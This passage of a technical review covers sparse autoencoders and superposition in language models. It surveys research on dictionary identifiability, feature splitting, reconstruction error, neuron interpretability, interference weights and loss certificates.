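*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves limits on which other dictionaries can reproduce the same activations. The theorem assumes that a dictionary of m atoms reproduces every activation exactly with at most k atoms active. It also assumes that this dictionary satisfies the lower half of restricted isometry for groups of 2k atoms, and that every combination of k features occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than k active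 atoms, and any dictionary with fewer than m atoms must sometimes use at least 2k. The theorem doesn't rule out wider dictionaries that also use k atoms, and no dataset comes close to containing all the combinations it requires.

The theorem does not show that a true dictionary exists. If one does, the theory implies that SAEs trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both. The paper tested this on five datasets and two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 16,384 atoms. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in an SAE trained on other data. For principal components, the median share with a counterpart was 1% and the maximum was 15%. This is a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate two components with similar variances. Embedding vectors also differ from the token-by-token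 activations that most certificates concern.

Another test repeats training on the same data with different random seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared five seeds at several layers and reported that the share of matching features ranged from about 6% to about 74%. Low agreement doesn't rule out a true dictionary, since training may fail to find it.

### Fitted dictionaries on data with known features

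Synthetic data let researchers compare fitted atoms directly with the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from random directions, typically with ten features active and strengths between 0 and 1. In the training data, the first feature never occurred with any feature from the second half of the list. One test set paired it only with those second-half features. The main score was the average correlation between the true strengths and the best-matching code entries, which is 1 for perfect recovery.

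FISTA, an iterative algorithm, used the true dictionary to solve a noise-tolerant form of basis pursuit separately for each activation. According to the main results, the correlation stayed at 0.95 or above from 50 to 10,000 features, though the paper's conclusion gives a minimum of 0.83. In a separate sweep with up to 200 features, the correlation for SAEs levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with enough dimensions for FISTA to succeed.

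To find out which part of the SAE was at fault, the team kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Even with this better inference, the correlation was only about 0.15 to 0.4, because the dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. A classical method that learned its own dictionary, by alternating between running FISTA and adjusting the dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95.

TopK SAEs were an exception on small problems. With 100 features, their atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and the dictionary supported a correlation of about 0.87. But only 49% of the atoms the encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part at this size. With 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor the alternating method found the right directions. Cosines were about 0.2 to 0.35, and only 3% of the atoms the TopK encoder activated were correct.

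Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle, but a shortage of data may explain part of the failure at 5,000 features. Those runs used 5,000 training samples, so each feature was active in only about ten. With 100 features, the alternating method reached 0.98 with 1,000 samples, in which each feature occurred about 100 times. Getting as many occurrences of each of 5,000 features would take 50,000 samples. More data was not enough for the SAEs, however. With 100 features and up to 100,000 samples, the TopK and ReLU designs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU, which zeroes readings below a learned threshold, fell below 0.1.

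The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were also barely sparse. With 100 features, they activated about 90% of their atoms on inputs with ten active features. Their sparsity penalty was a thousandth of the one used for FISTA, and a larger penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found much better recovery when features were less crowded. They placed 1,000 features, each active on about 1% of inputs, in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some encoder direction was above 0.95.

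| SAE design | Features recovered | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK (limits the average number active) | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka (trains nested dictionaries together) | 83.7% | 0.982 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |

Random directions would have an average best cosine of about 0.15 here, so the ReLU SAE did little better than chance. Fixing some atoms to known feature directions raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%.

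Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary is correct. Tang and colleagues show that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. For example, suppose two features lie along the axes of a plane and appear one at a time. An encoder with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives the first feature the code (2, 1) and the second the code (1, 2). The atoms (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) then reconstruct both activations exactly. The true directions are at right angles, but the atoms have a cosine of −0.8, so the measured overlap would be an artefact of the fit. Allowing only one active atom at a time rules out this solution, which may help explain why the designs with hard limits did well.

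Their analysis approximates the loss by treating features as if they appeared one at a time. The stated error limit requires each of 1,000 features to be active on at most 0.1% of inputs. The benchmark's features are active ten times as often, so the limit does not apply to the benchmark.

This comparison isn't possible on a real model, so researchers use stand-ins for the true features. Tang and colleagues used the average CLIP image embedding of each ImageNet class as a presumed feature. No direction in the TopK SAE had a cosine above 0.95 with any of these averages, and the average best cosine was 0.52. A class average may not be a feature, so the mismatch is hard to interpret.

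Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on codes from language models and tested them on eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, the average accuracy was 92.4% with the alternating method and 92.2% with either the SAE or the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 95.8% with the alternating method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with raw activations. These results show that sparse optimization is practical with 16,384 atoms and keeps slightly more label information than the SAE. However, a classifier can do well by combining many wrong directions, so these accuracies don't establish that either dictionary is correct.

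### Dictionary width and feature splitting

Since nobody knows how many features a language model has, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used synthetic data to train SAEs of different widths and tested whether the atoms active for a pair of features were the union of those active for each feature alone. Agreement improved sharply once the width was close to the true number of features. But with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, agreement was sometimes already high in narrower SAEs, so high agreement doesn't establish that the width is right.

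Widening a dictionary can also change what its atoms represent. In feature splitting, several specific atoms replace one general atom. In absorption, a general atom no longer activates on inputs where a more specific atom does. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the sparsity objective, which rewards an SAE for using one atom where two would be more accurate.

Absorption can make an SAE's atoms overlap even when the underlying features don't. Suppose "starts with a" and "starts with ab" have directions p and c at right angles, and a word beginning with "ab" has the activation p + c. Representing this activation with atoms along p and c requires both to be active. A single atom along p + c can also represent it, but that atom's cosine with p is 0.71. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports a similar mixture in a 2,048-atom SAE, whose "ab" atom is roughly 0.85 times the "ab" atom of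 a 131,072-atom SAE plus 0.36 times that larger SAE's "a" atom. The 2,048-atom SAE's "a" atom responds to only 24% of words that begin with "ab".

There is a further ambiguity when one feature is active only if another is. An activation with strengths s for p and t for c can also be written as

sp + tc = (s + t)p + t(c − p).

Both versions use two atoms and activate them on the same inputs, but the atoms in one version, p and c, are at right angles, while those in the other, p and c − p, have a cosine of −0.71. The activations therefore don't determine how much the atoms overlap, no matter how many an analyst collects.

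The same paper finds that many directions persist as dictionaries grow, contrary to the view that features keep splitting. Its SAEs, trained on the two embedding models, had between 512 and 131,072 atoms. In the 4,096-atom SAEs, 72.6% of directions on one model and 69.4% on the other had a match in every larger SAE. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added a long tail of specific ones.

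The paper's theory explains why common features might persist. An SAE whose reconstruction is close enough to optimal recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below the m-th most common, where m is the number of atoms. The proof assumes, among other things, that no feature always accompanies another, although a second theorem covers simple hierarchies. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers on the order of √m features, or 64 for 4,096 atoms, ignoring constants. The observed persistence is therefore much greater than the theorem guarantees.

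The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a wide enough dictionary. Recovery of the "a" feature did fall at middle widths and rise again at the largest. But the dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs were allowed as many active atoms as the widest ones. Some apparent effects of width may therefore come from allowing too few active atoms.

A certificate still depends on the width of the SAE even when atoms persist. In the 3,072 dimensions of the Gemini embedding model, the minimum total overlap is 1,365 for 4,096 atoms and about 5.5 million for 131,072. Computing the bound only from the persistent atoms of the 4,096-atom SAE would avoid this growth, but those roughly 2,970 atoms are fewer than the dimensions, so the bound would be zero. Dictionaries matched at a cosine of 0.7 can also have very different overlaps, because two atoms at right angles in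 one dictionary can each have that cosine with atoms in the other that are nearly identical to one another.

### Sparsity and the unexplained remainder

An SAE with a TopK encoder always produces a sparse code, even when the activation itself is not sparse. A better test of the activation's sparsity is how much of it the code fails to reconstruct.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for ordinary SAEs with 64 active atoms. The relative error is the length of the remainder divided by the length of the activation, and its square is approximately the unexplained share. "Loss recovered" is 100% if the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0% if it does no better than with the activation replaced by zeros.

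| Model and layer | Relative error | Unexplained share, roughly | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.34 | 12% | 95% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.33 | 11% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 0.49 | 24% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.59 | 35% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 6 | 0.57 | 32% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 0.50 | 25% | 96% |

These remainders are too large for the noise-tolerant OMP guarantee to apply, as were those of the Pythia SAE of Nelson and colleagues. They matter much less for predicting text, although the baseline for comparison, replacing activations with zeros, is so damaging that it is easy to beat.

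Some of the error comes from the encoder. Mendoza-Smith also trained SAEs whose atoms have only a few nonzero entries, at positions fixed before training. Using OMP instead of the encoder with these dictionaries reduced the error by 15% to 25%, so most of it remained. Two other compressed-sensing algorithms improved on the encoder less than OMP did, although they usually do well on idealized data. Mendoza-Smith attributes this to activations being "not exactly k-sparse in the learned dictionary". High overlap among the atoms could also make these algorithms less accurate, so their weaker results don't establish that the activations aren't exactly k-sparse.

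Those SAEs were small, and the main experiments used only 200,000 training tokens. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) trained much larger ones. A dictionary of about 128,000 atoms explained 71.1% of the variance after 640 million tokens and 72.0% after 1.28 billion. Doubling the number of atoms raised the best result by 2 to 3 percentage points, so a larger dictionary can capture some of the structure that a smaller one misses. At that rate, explaining 99% would take about 11 more doublings, or more than 200 million atoms, but the rate may not hold.

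Some SAEs explain more than 72% of the variance. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, and Vompa's explained about 99.9% in Qwen3-4B. These percentages are hard to compare across models because they depend on the number of active atoms and on whether a few large directions dominate the variance.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some concepts vary along a curve that no single direction can represent. Bhalla and colleagues found such curves in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. The curves also affect the model's behaviour, because moving an activation from the centre of one value to the centre of the next changed the output probabilities smoothly.

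Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a small, fixed group of atoms spans each curve. They added atoms one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, and measured how much of the concept's variation the atoms reconstructed. If a fixed group spans the curve, this amount should level off once the number of atoms equals the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

Averaged over five SAE designs and several concepts, it levelled off only well beyond that number. Several atoms often responded to the same part of a curve. When the concept was years, most SAEs had some atoms that tracked the final digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains some of the disagreement between training runs, since many sets of atoms can cover the same curve equally well.

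*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an SAE must split a feature to reconstruct it accurately if the feature occupies more dimensions than the number of atoms that may be active for it. For example, if a feature is a circle in a plane and only one atom may be active, keeping the error below 10% at every point takes 32 evenly spaced atoms. If two may be active, three atoms spaced 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly.

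The circle is one concept in both cases, but the total squared overlap is 480 for the 32 atoms and 1.5 for the three. Each total equals the Welch minimum, so both certificates would be exact, but neither would measure interference between different concepts. The Gram matrix doesn't show which atoms belong to the same concept either. When Bhalla and colleagues took three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, they could not group the atoms by concept using cosines, but statistics on which atoms were active together worked much better.

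### Superposition in neurons and in the residual stream

A more basic objection is that networks may not use superposition much. Most of the recent argument concerns the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Most certificates concern the residual stream, so superposition in the neurons and superposition in the residual stream need separate treatment.

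In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match clean features, and offered superposition as an explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. A car feature in the image model InceptionV1 had seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, with later neurons recovering it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

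Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons that represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smaller ones should have shown more arbitrary mixtures, but they didn't.

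Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Someone who watched the neuron develop would clearly see these as related, but a judge who saw only the final neuron might not.

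Two groups have added support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict their activity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

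Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its capacity, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition there would add too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites evidence that when one method splits a network's weights into simpler parts, fewer parts are active in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

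Evidence from toy models is mixed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Removing an unintended mixing of the inputs eliminated the network's advantage. The network later trained with fourth-power error, described in the previous section, did learn all 100 functions, so the training loss appears to matter.

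One reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), examines sparsity by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. This does not show that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is the claim that matters for superposition.

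Neuron behaviour is also weak evidence for or against superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be orthogonal without lining up with neurons. With two neurons, for example, features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) each involve both neurons but do not overlap. Neurons that respond to several features therefore do not prove superposition, and finding neurons that respond to only one feature does not show whether the residual stream has superposition.

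If each neuron represents one feature, the true feature directions are the neuron axes and their overlap is zero. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms fitted to the activations of 512 such neurons would still have a certified total of at least 28,672, so the certificate would not describe the true features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a dictionary of about 4,096 atoms, but the neurons in its model did not appear to represent one feature each. Cammarata notes that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

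That finding would not undermine certificates for the residual stream, such as Javidnia's for Llama. Clean neurons would even provide a dictionary whose width no analyst had to choose. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons that write to 4,096 dimensions, so after rescaling to length 1 their output directions must have a total squared overlap of at least 35,840. This total doesn't measure harmful interference, because two neurons that both promote "John" add to it even though they reinforce each other. Only evidence that the residual stream itself holds no more features than dimensions would undermine the certificates as claims about the model, and Linsefors expects it to hold more.

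## Whether overlap changes what the model does

Even if the residual stream holds more features than dimensions, the resulting overlap does not necessarily hurt the model. Its effect depends on which features are active together and how later layers read them, and the Gram matrix does not contain this information.

### Two features with an overlap of 0.3

Suppose features 1 and 2 have directions of length 1 with an inner product of 0.3, and each has strength 1 when it is on. A decoder takes the inner product of the activation with direction 1 and sets any result below 0.5 to zero. If only feature 2 is on, the reading is 0.3 and the threshold removes it. If only feature 1 is on, the reading is 1, which is correct. The decoder is wrong only when both are on, because the reading is then 1.3 instead of 1.

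Multiplying the surviving readings by a fixed gain can reduce this error. If feature 2 were on every time feature 1 was, a gain of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, would remove the error. If feature 2 were on only half of those times, no single gain would be right both with and without it. In the table, both features are on equally often, and the errors are mean squared errors over the tokens where feature 1 is on.

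| Joint activity | Each feature on | Both on | Error without a gain | Best gain | Error with the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.996 | 0.0009 |
| Frequent and independent | 50% | 25% | 0.045 | 0.86 | 0.017 |
| Correlated | 10% | 9% | 0.081 | 0.78 | 0.005 |

The total squared overlap is 0.18 in every row. The correlated pair starts with the largest error, but the gain removes nearly all of it because the interference is predictable. The independent pair keeps more than a third of its error.

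Directions at right angles would give no error in any row, so overlap does little harm here but has no advantage. It becomes useful when dimensions are scarce. Suppose two features are always on together, and an autoencoder with tied weights computes each feature's reading as its direction's squared length times its own strength, plus the inner product of the two directions times the other feature's strength. If both features have strength 1 and share one direction with a squared length of 1/2, each reading is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. This takes one dimension and a total squared length of 1, whereas directions at right angles would take two dimensions and a total of 2. However, if one feature appears alone, both it and its absent partner get a reading of 1/2.

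### Words that occur together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* extends this argument to many features. If the strengths of m features always lie in a d-dimensional subspace, one linear map can recover them all using directions whose squared lengths sum to d. A network that instead keeps its directions nearly orthogonal and filters the remaining interference with a ReLU needs each direction to have length close to 1, so the squared lengths sum to about m. When d is much smaller than m, weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours overlap among correlated features.

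The team first tested 12 synthetic features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder also arranged the feature directions in a circle, so that neighbouring features reinforced each other. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative readings. With 12 dimensions, the features no longer overlapped.

The main experiment used real text. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of 10,000 common words, excluding words such as "the", occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. An autoencoder with tied weights and a ReLU, trained on about 1.6 million blocks, compressed each list and then rebuilt it. The features were the words themselves, so the experiment had natural correlations and a known set of true features, which no language model has.

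With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned with weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they occurred near one another in the text. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. "December" raised the reading of "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

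The word "Beatles" shows both helpful overlap and filtering. The network barely reconstructed the word when it appeared alone, but explained more than half its variance in real passages. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. In an 800-dimensional network, the 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear readability, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, so most of the words the network could recover still needed filtering.

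The evidence from language models is indirect. The paper cites earlier work that found circles of months and clusters of related features in trained language models, and its small networks reproduce both patterns. But networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number also arrange the numbers in circles, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation, even though no two numbers occur together more often than others. In one such network, accuracy was 94% when only the directions for the sines and cosines were kept, and 3% when they were removed. A circle of months in a language model is therefore not enough to show that its overlaps help with reconstruction. One would have to check, as the team did for "Beatles", whether a feature is easier to read when the features it usually occurs with are also active than when it is active alone.

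### Decoder overlap and encoder cross-talk

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much of an SAE's overlap its codes put to use. They define the effective interference of atoms i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ,

where πᵢⱼ is the share of tokens on which both atoms are active and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. For the pair with overlap 0.3, this gives 0.0003 when joint activity is rare, 0.075 when it is frequent and 0.027 when it is correlated.

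Most pairs of atoms in a wide dictionary are rarely active together. If an SAE activates exactly 40 of 16,384 atoms on every token, the average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. The total squared overlap gives such a pair the same weight as one that is active together in every sentence.

The average squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of the atoms' individual contributions and the effective interference of all pairs. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive term constructive because it adds to that length. Calling a term constructive in this sense is a weaker claim than the one about "Beatles". All three rows of the table above have positive interference, including the row where joint activity leaves an error that no gain can remove. As Costa and Tolooshams also caution, the sign of a term does not determine whether the reconstruction gets better or worse.

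Their main experiments trained four kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms and about 40 active at once. They began with a restricted version in which each atom had length 1, had no bias and served as its own readout vector. They proved that a small training step on this version reduces the overlap between two atoms that are active together. This effect is absent for pairs that are never active together. As this predicts, pairs that were often and strongly active together ended up close to right angles. The dictionary's total squared overlap rose during training while the squared effective interference fell from its peak, so tracking only the geometry would have given the false impression that interference was getting worse.

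Costa and Tolooshams then relaxed the restrictions one at a time. When they allowed a bias, the SAE learned biases that roughly cancelled the average interference on each atom. When they allowed a gain, atoms with positive incoming interference learned a gain below 1, like the decoder in the two-feature example. Both adjustments let atoms that are active together keep a positive overlap.

A separate encoder gave the SAE the most freedom. For two atoms with overlap 0.3, the readout vector (a₁ − 0.3a₂)/0.91 responds with 1 to the first atom and 0 to the second, so the overlap causes no cross-talk. In the trained SAEs, atoms that were often active together tended to overlap positively in the decoder, while the encoder's response to the partner stayed near zero. The encoder can't eliminate cross-talk, because unit-gain readouts have a minimum total, but it can leave the cross-talk on pairs that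 rarely occur together, where it seldom affects a reading.

In SAEs with separate encoders, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and their net contribution was about 15–25%. For example, if the total were 45% and the net 20%, positive interactions would add 32.5% and negative interactions would subtract 12.5%. Interactions between atoms are therefore a large part of an SAE's output, and training does not generally minimize them.

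All of these figures describe the SAE's codes. If interference from one atom wrongly switches on another, effective interference counts the result as ordinary joint activity. Any mismatch between the dictionary and the model's features also affects the measure, as when an atom has absorbed part of another feature. Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns in SAEs trained on handwritten digits and in released SAEs for language models, so the findings are less likely to be a quirk of one layer, but they don't establish any effect on the model's predictions.

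### Weights that raise the loss

Measuring how overlap affects a model's behavior requires removing something from the model and checking the loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) does this for a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It studies virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one component on another through the residual stream. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is useless or harmful. Anthropic had earlier built toy models to reproduce suspected cases of such weights.

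Their opening example concerns the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The team attributes the weight to compression, since training would not favor a large weight here if each virtual weight could be set separately. Training a wider version of the model would test that explanation. The example avoids the problem of an unreliable dictionary, because both ends of the weight are ordinary tokens.

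To cover the MLP block as well, the team replaced it with a transcoder, a sparse network of 4,096 features that approximates the block's output, and corrected for the remaining error. The model has only 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, and each virtual weight gets two scores.

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of an output token, it is

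½ × average of w²s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to that token. This approximates the distance between the predictions with and without the weight. Suppose the source has strength 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective, because nothing else in the model is voting its token down. Unlike the gradient-based interaction weights in Javidnia's certificate, this score averages over the model's own predictions instead of relying on the token that came next.

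A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpfulness is the more direct measure but takes much more compute. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and the team used a billion tokens to estimate the averages for a sample of 7,765 weights.

Large virtual weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes not. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. The most effective weights of each type were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness cannot separate them there.

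The team then deleted weights, starting with the least effective. The unpruned model has a loss of 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. Deleting 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Most connections that pass through the narrow residual stream therefore make almost no difference to the predictions, however large they look. But the useful connections were not a small set. About 47.6% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, and keeping only 1% of all weights damaged the model badly.

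Harmful weights were common but weak. In the sample, the helpful scores added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. This is the best direct evidence that a trained transformer contains interference that harms its performance, and that the harm is small compared with the benefit of the useful connections.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger models. The small model's output splits exactly into virtual weights only because it has no normalization layers, and measuring helpfulness on a frontier model would take far too much compute. Anthropic had previously found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that are never active together across millions of tokens. This is consistent with many connections being inert, but without loss measurements it does not establish how many of the others do harm. The Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests that a different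 choice of components may leave fewer weights to explain, which would change the percentages above.

### Fine-tuning around nearly orthogonal atoms

Miller and colleagues deliberately reduced overlap in Gemma 2 2B and tested whether changing one feature then disturbed the others less. They first fine-tuned an SAE with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its atoms. To limit computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms out of 65,536 at each training step. They then froze the atoms, placed the SAE after layer 13 of 26 so that all of that layer's output passed through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems with the SAE in place. They did this with three penalty strengths and once with no penalty.

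The main test swapped first names. The team found 12 atoms that represented male names and tried every ordered pair of names on each of 30 word problems, for 3,960 cases. Whenever the atom for the old name became active, they switched it off and activated the atom for the new one. An isolated intervention should change the name without changing the reasoning.

| Measure | No penalty | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
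|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text preserved (higher is better) | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Change in atoms used (lower is better) | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |

The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest one, rising at each step between. This is the clearest gain. The table also measures side effects in two ways, by the share of the original answer that survives, in order, in the new one, and by comparing which atoms the model used. Both measures improved slightly with the strongest penalty but got worse with the two weaker ones, although those penalties also reduced overlap. If overlap alone controlled the side effects, all three penalties should have reduced them.

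The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on the mathematics problems or the score for how well short descriptions matched the atoms. Its main drawback was the training time, about eight hours for the SAE and another 16 for the model, each on four large GPUs. A dictionary with less overlap is also of limited use for the original model, because the team had to adapt the model to it.

Each penalty had only one training run, so the reported confidence intervals cover variation between test cases but not between runs. The names also make an easy test, because changing who writes the letters does not change how many pages they write. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this. In additional tests with locations and animals, the atoms used also changed less under the strongest penalty. A harder and more informative test would change a feature that the calculation depends on and check whether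 only the right steps change.

Their theorem, which limits the distortion from an intervention in terms of mean squared overlap, is too loose to explain the result. The limit is proportional to (m − 1) times the mean squared overlap, a product that is at least 27 for a dictionary of this size, and to a term that includes the square of the inserted strength. The team inserted names at a strength of 200. The distortion is a squared distance between two lists of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 2. For the theorem to guarantee less than that, the output would have to depend so weakly on the atoms that a strength of 200 moved its scores by at most about 0.4. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for any insertion strong enough to change the output much, even with an ideal dictionary, and the evidence that interventions are more isolated comes from the experiment.

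### A certificate for the loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound the model's loss, which is closer to its behaviour. They build a proxy by replacing the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and running the rest of the model as usual. If the proxy predicts text well enough, they can use it to prove an upper bound on the original model's average loss.

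The loss is the usual next-token loss in bits, except that the paper first averages the model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The proof needs the loss to have a limited range, and the averaging stops it from growing without limit when the model gives the correct token a probability near zero. Every loss then lies in an interval of width Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The paper calls the certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is also about 17 bits for that model.

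The proxy may use only atoms that appeared in a separate calibration sample of 2.24 million tokens. With 95% confidence, the original model's loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- the measured loss of the proxy;
- the reconstruction gap, which is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the SAE version;
- Δ times the share of test sequences that need an atom missing from the calibration sample;
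- a margin for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N test sequences.

For Llama-3-8B with the SAE at layer 30 and 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the terms are 6.206, 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748 bits, which sum to a certificate of about 7.92 bits. With only an eighth of the calibration text, almost 25% of test sequences needed a missing atom, and the certificate rose to 12.05 bits.

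A stricter version of the certificate widens part of the sampling margin enough to hold for every possible set of atoms of the same size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report the first sample sizes at which this stricter certificate beat uniform guessing.

| Model | Sequences | Stricter certificate | Simple certificate | Direct bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 13.96 | 9.18 | 7.62 | 15.62 |
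| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 16.91 | 8.34 | 6.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 16.46 | 8.24 | 5.59 | 16.97 |

The stricter version is not statistically necessary, because the calibration text fixes the set of atoms before testing begins. If the measured terms for Llama stayed the same, the simple certificate would need only about 60 sequences. The direct bound in the table is the original model's measured loss on test text plus a sampling margin. It doesn't use an SAE and is always tighter. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this because they want to find out whether the SAE keeps enough information to support a bound.

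For Llama, the results depended heavily on the layer. In the next table, "Limit" is the value the certificate approaches as the amount of test data grows without bound. The last column shows how often the original model and the SAE version rank the same token first.

| Layer | Proxy loss | Reconstruction gap | Limit | Sequences needed (stricter) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | Never | 1% |
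| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | Never | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | Never | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | Never | 18% |
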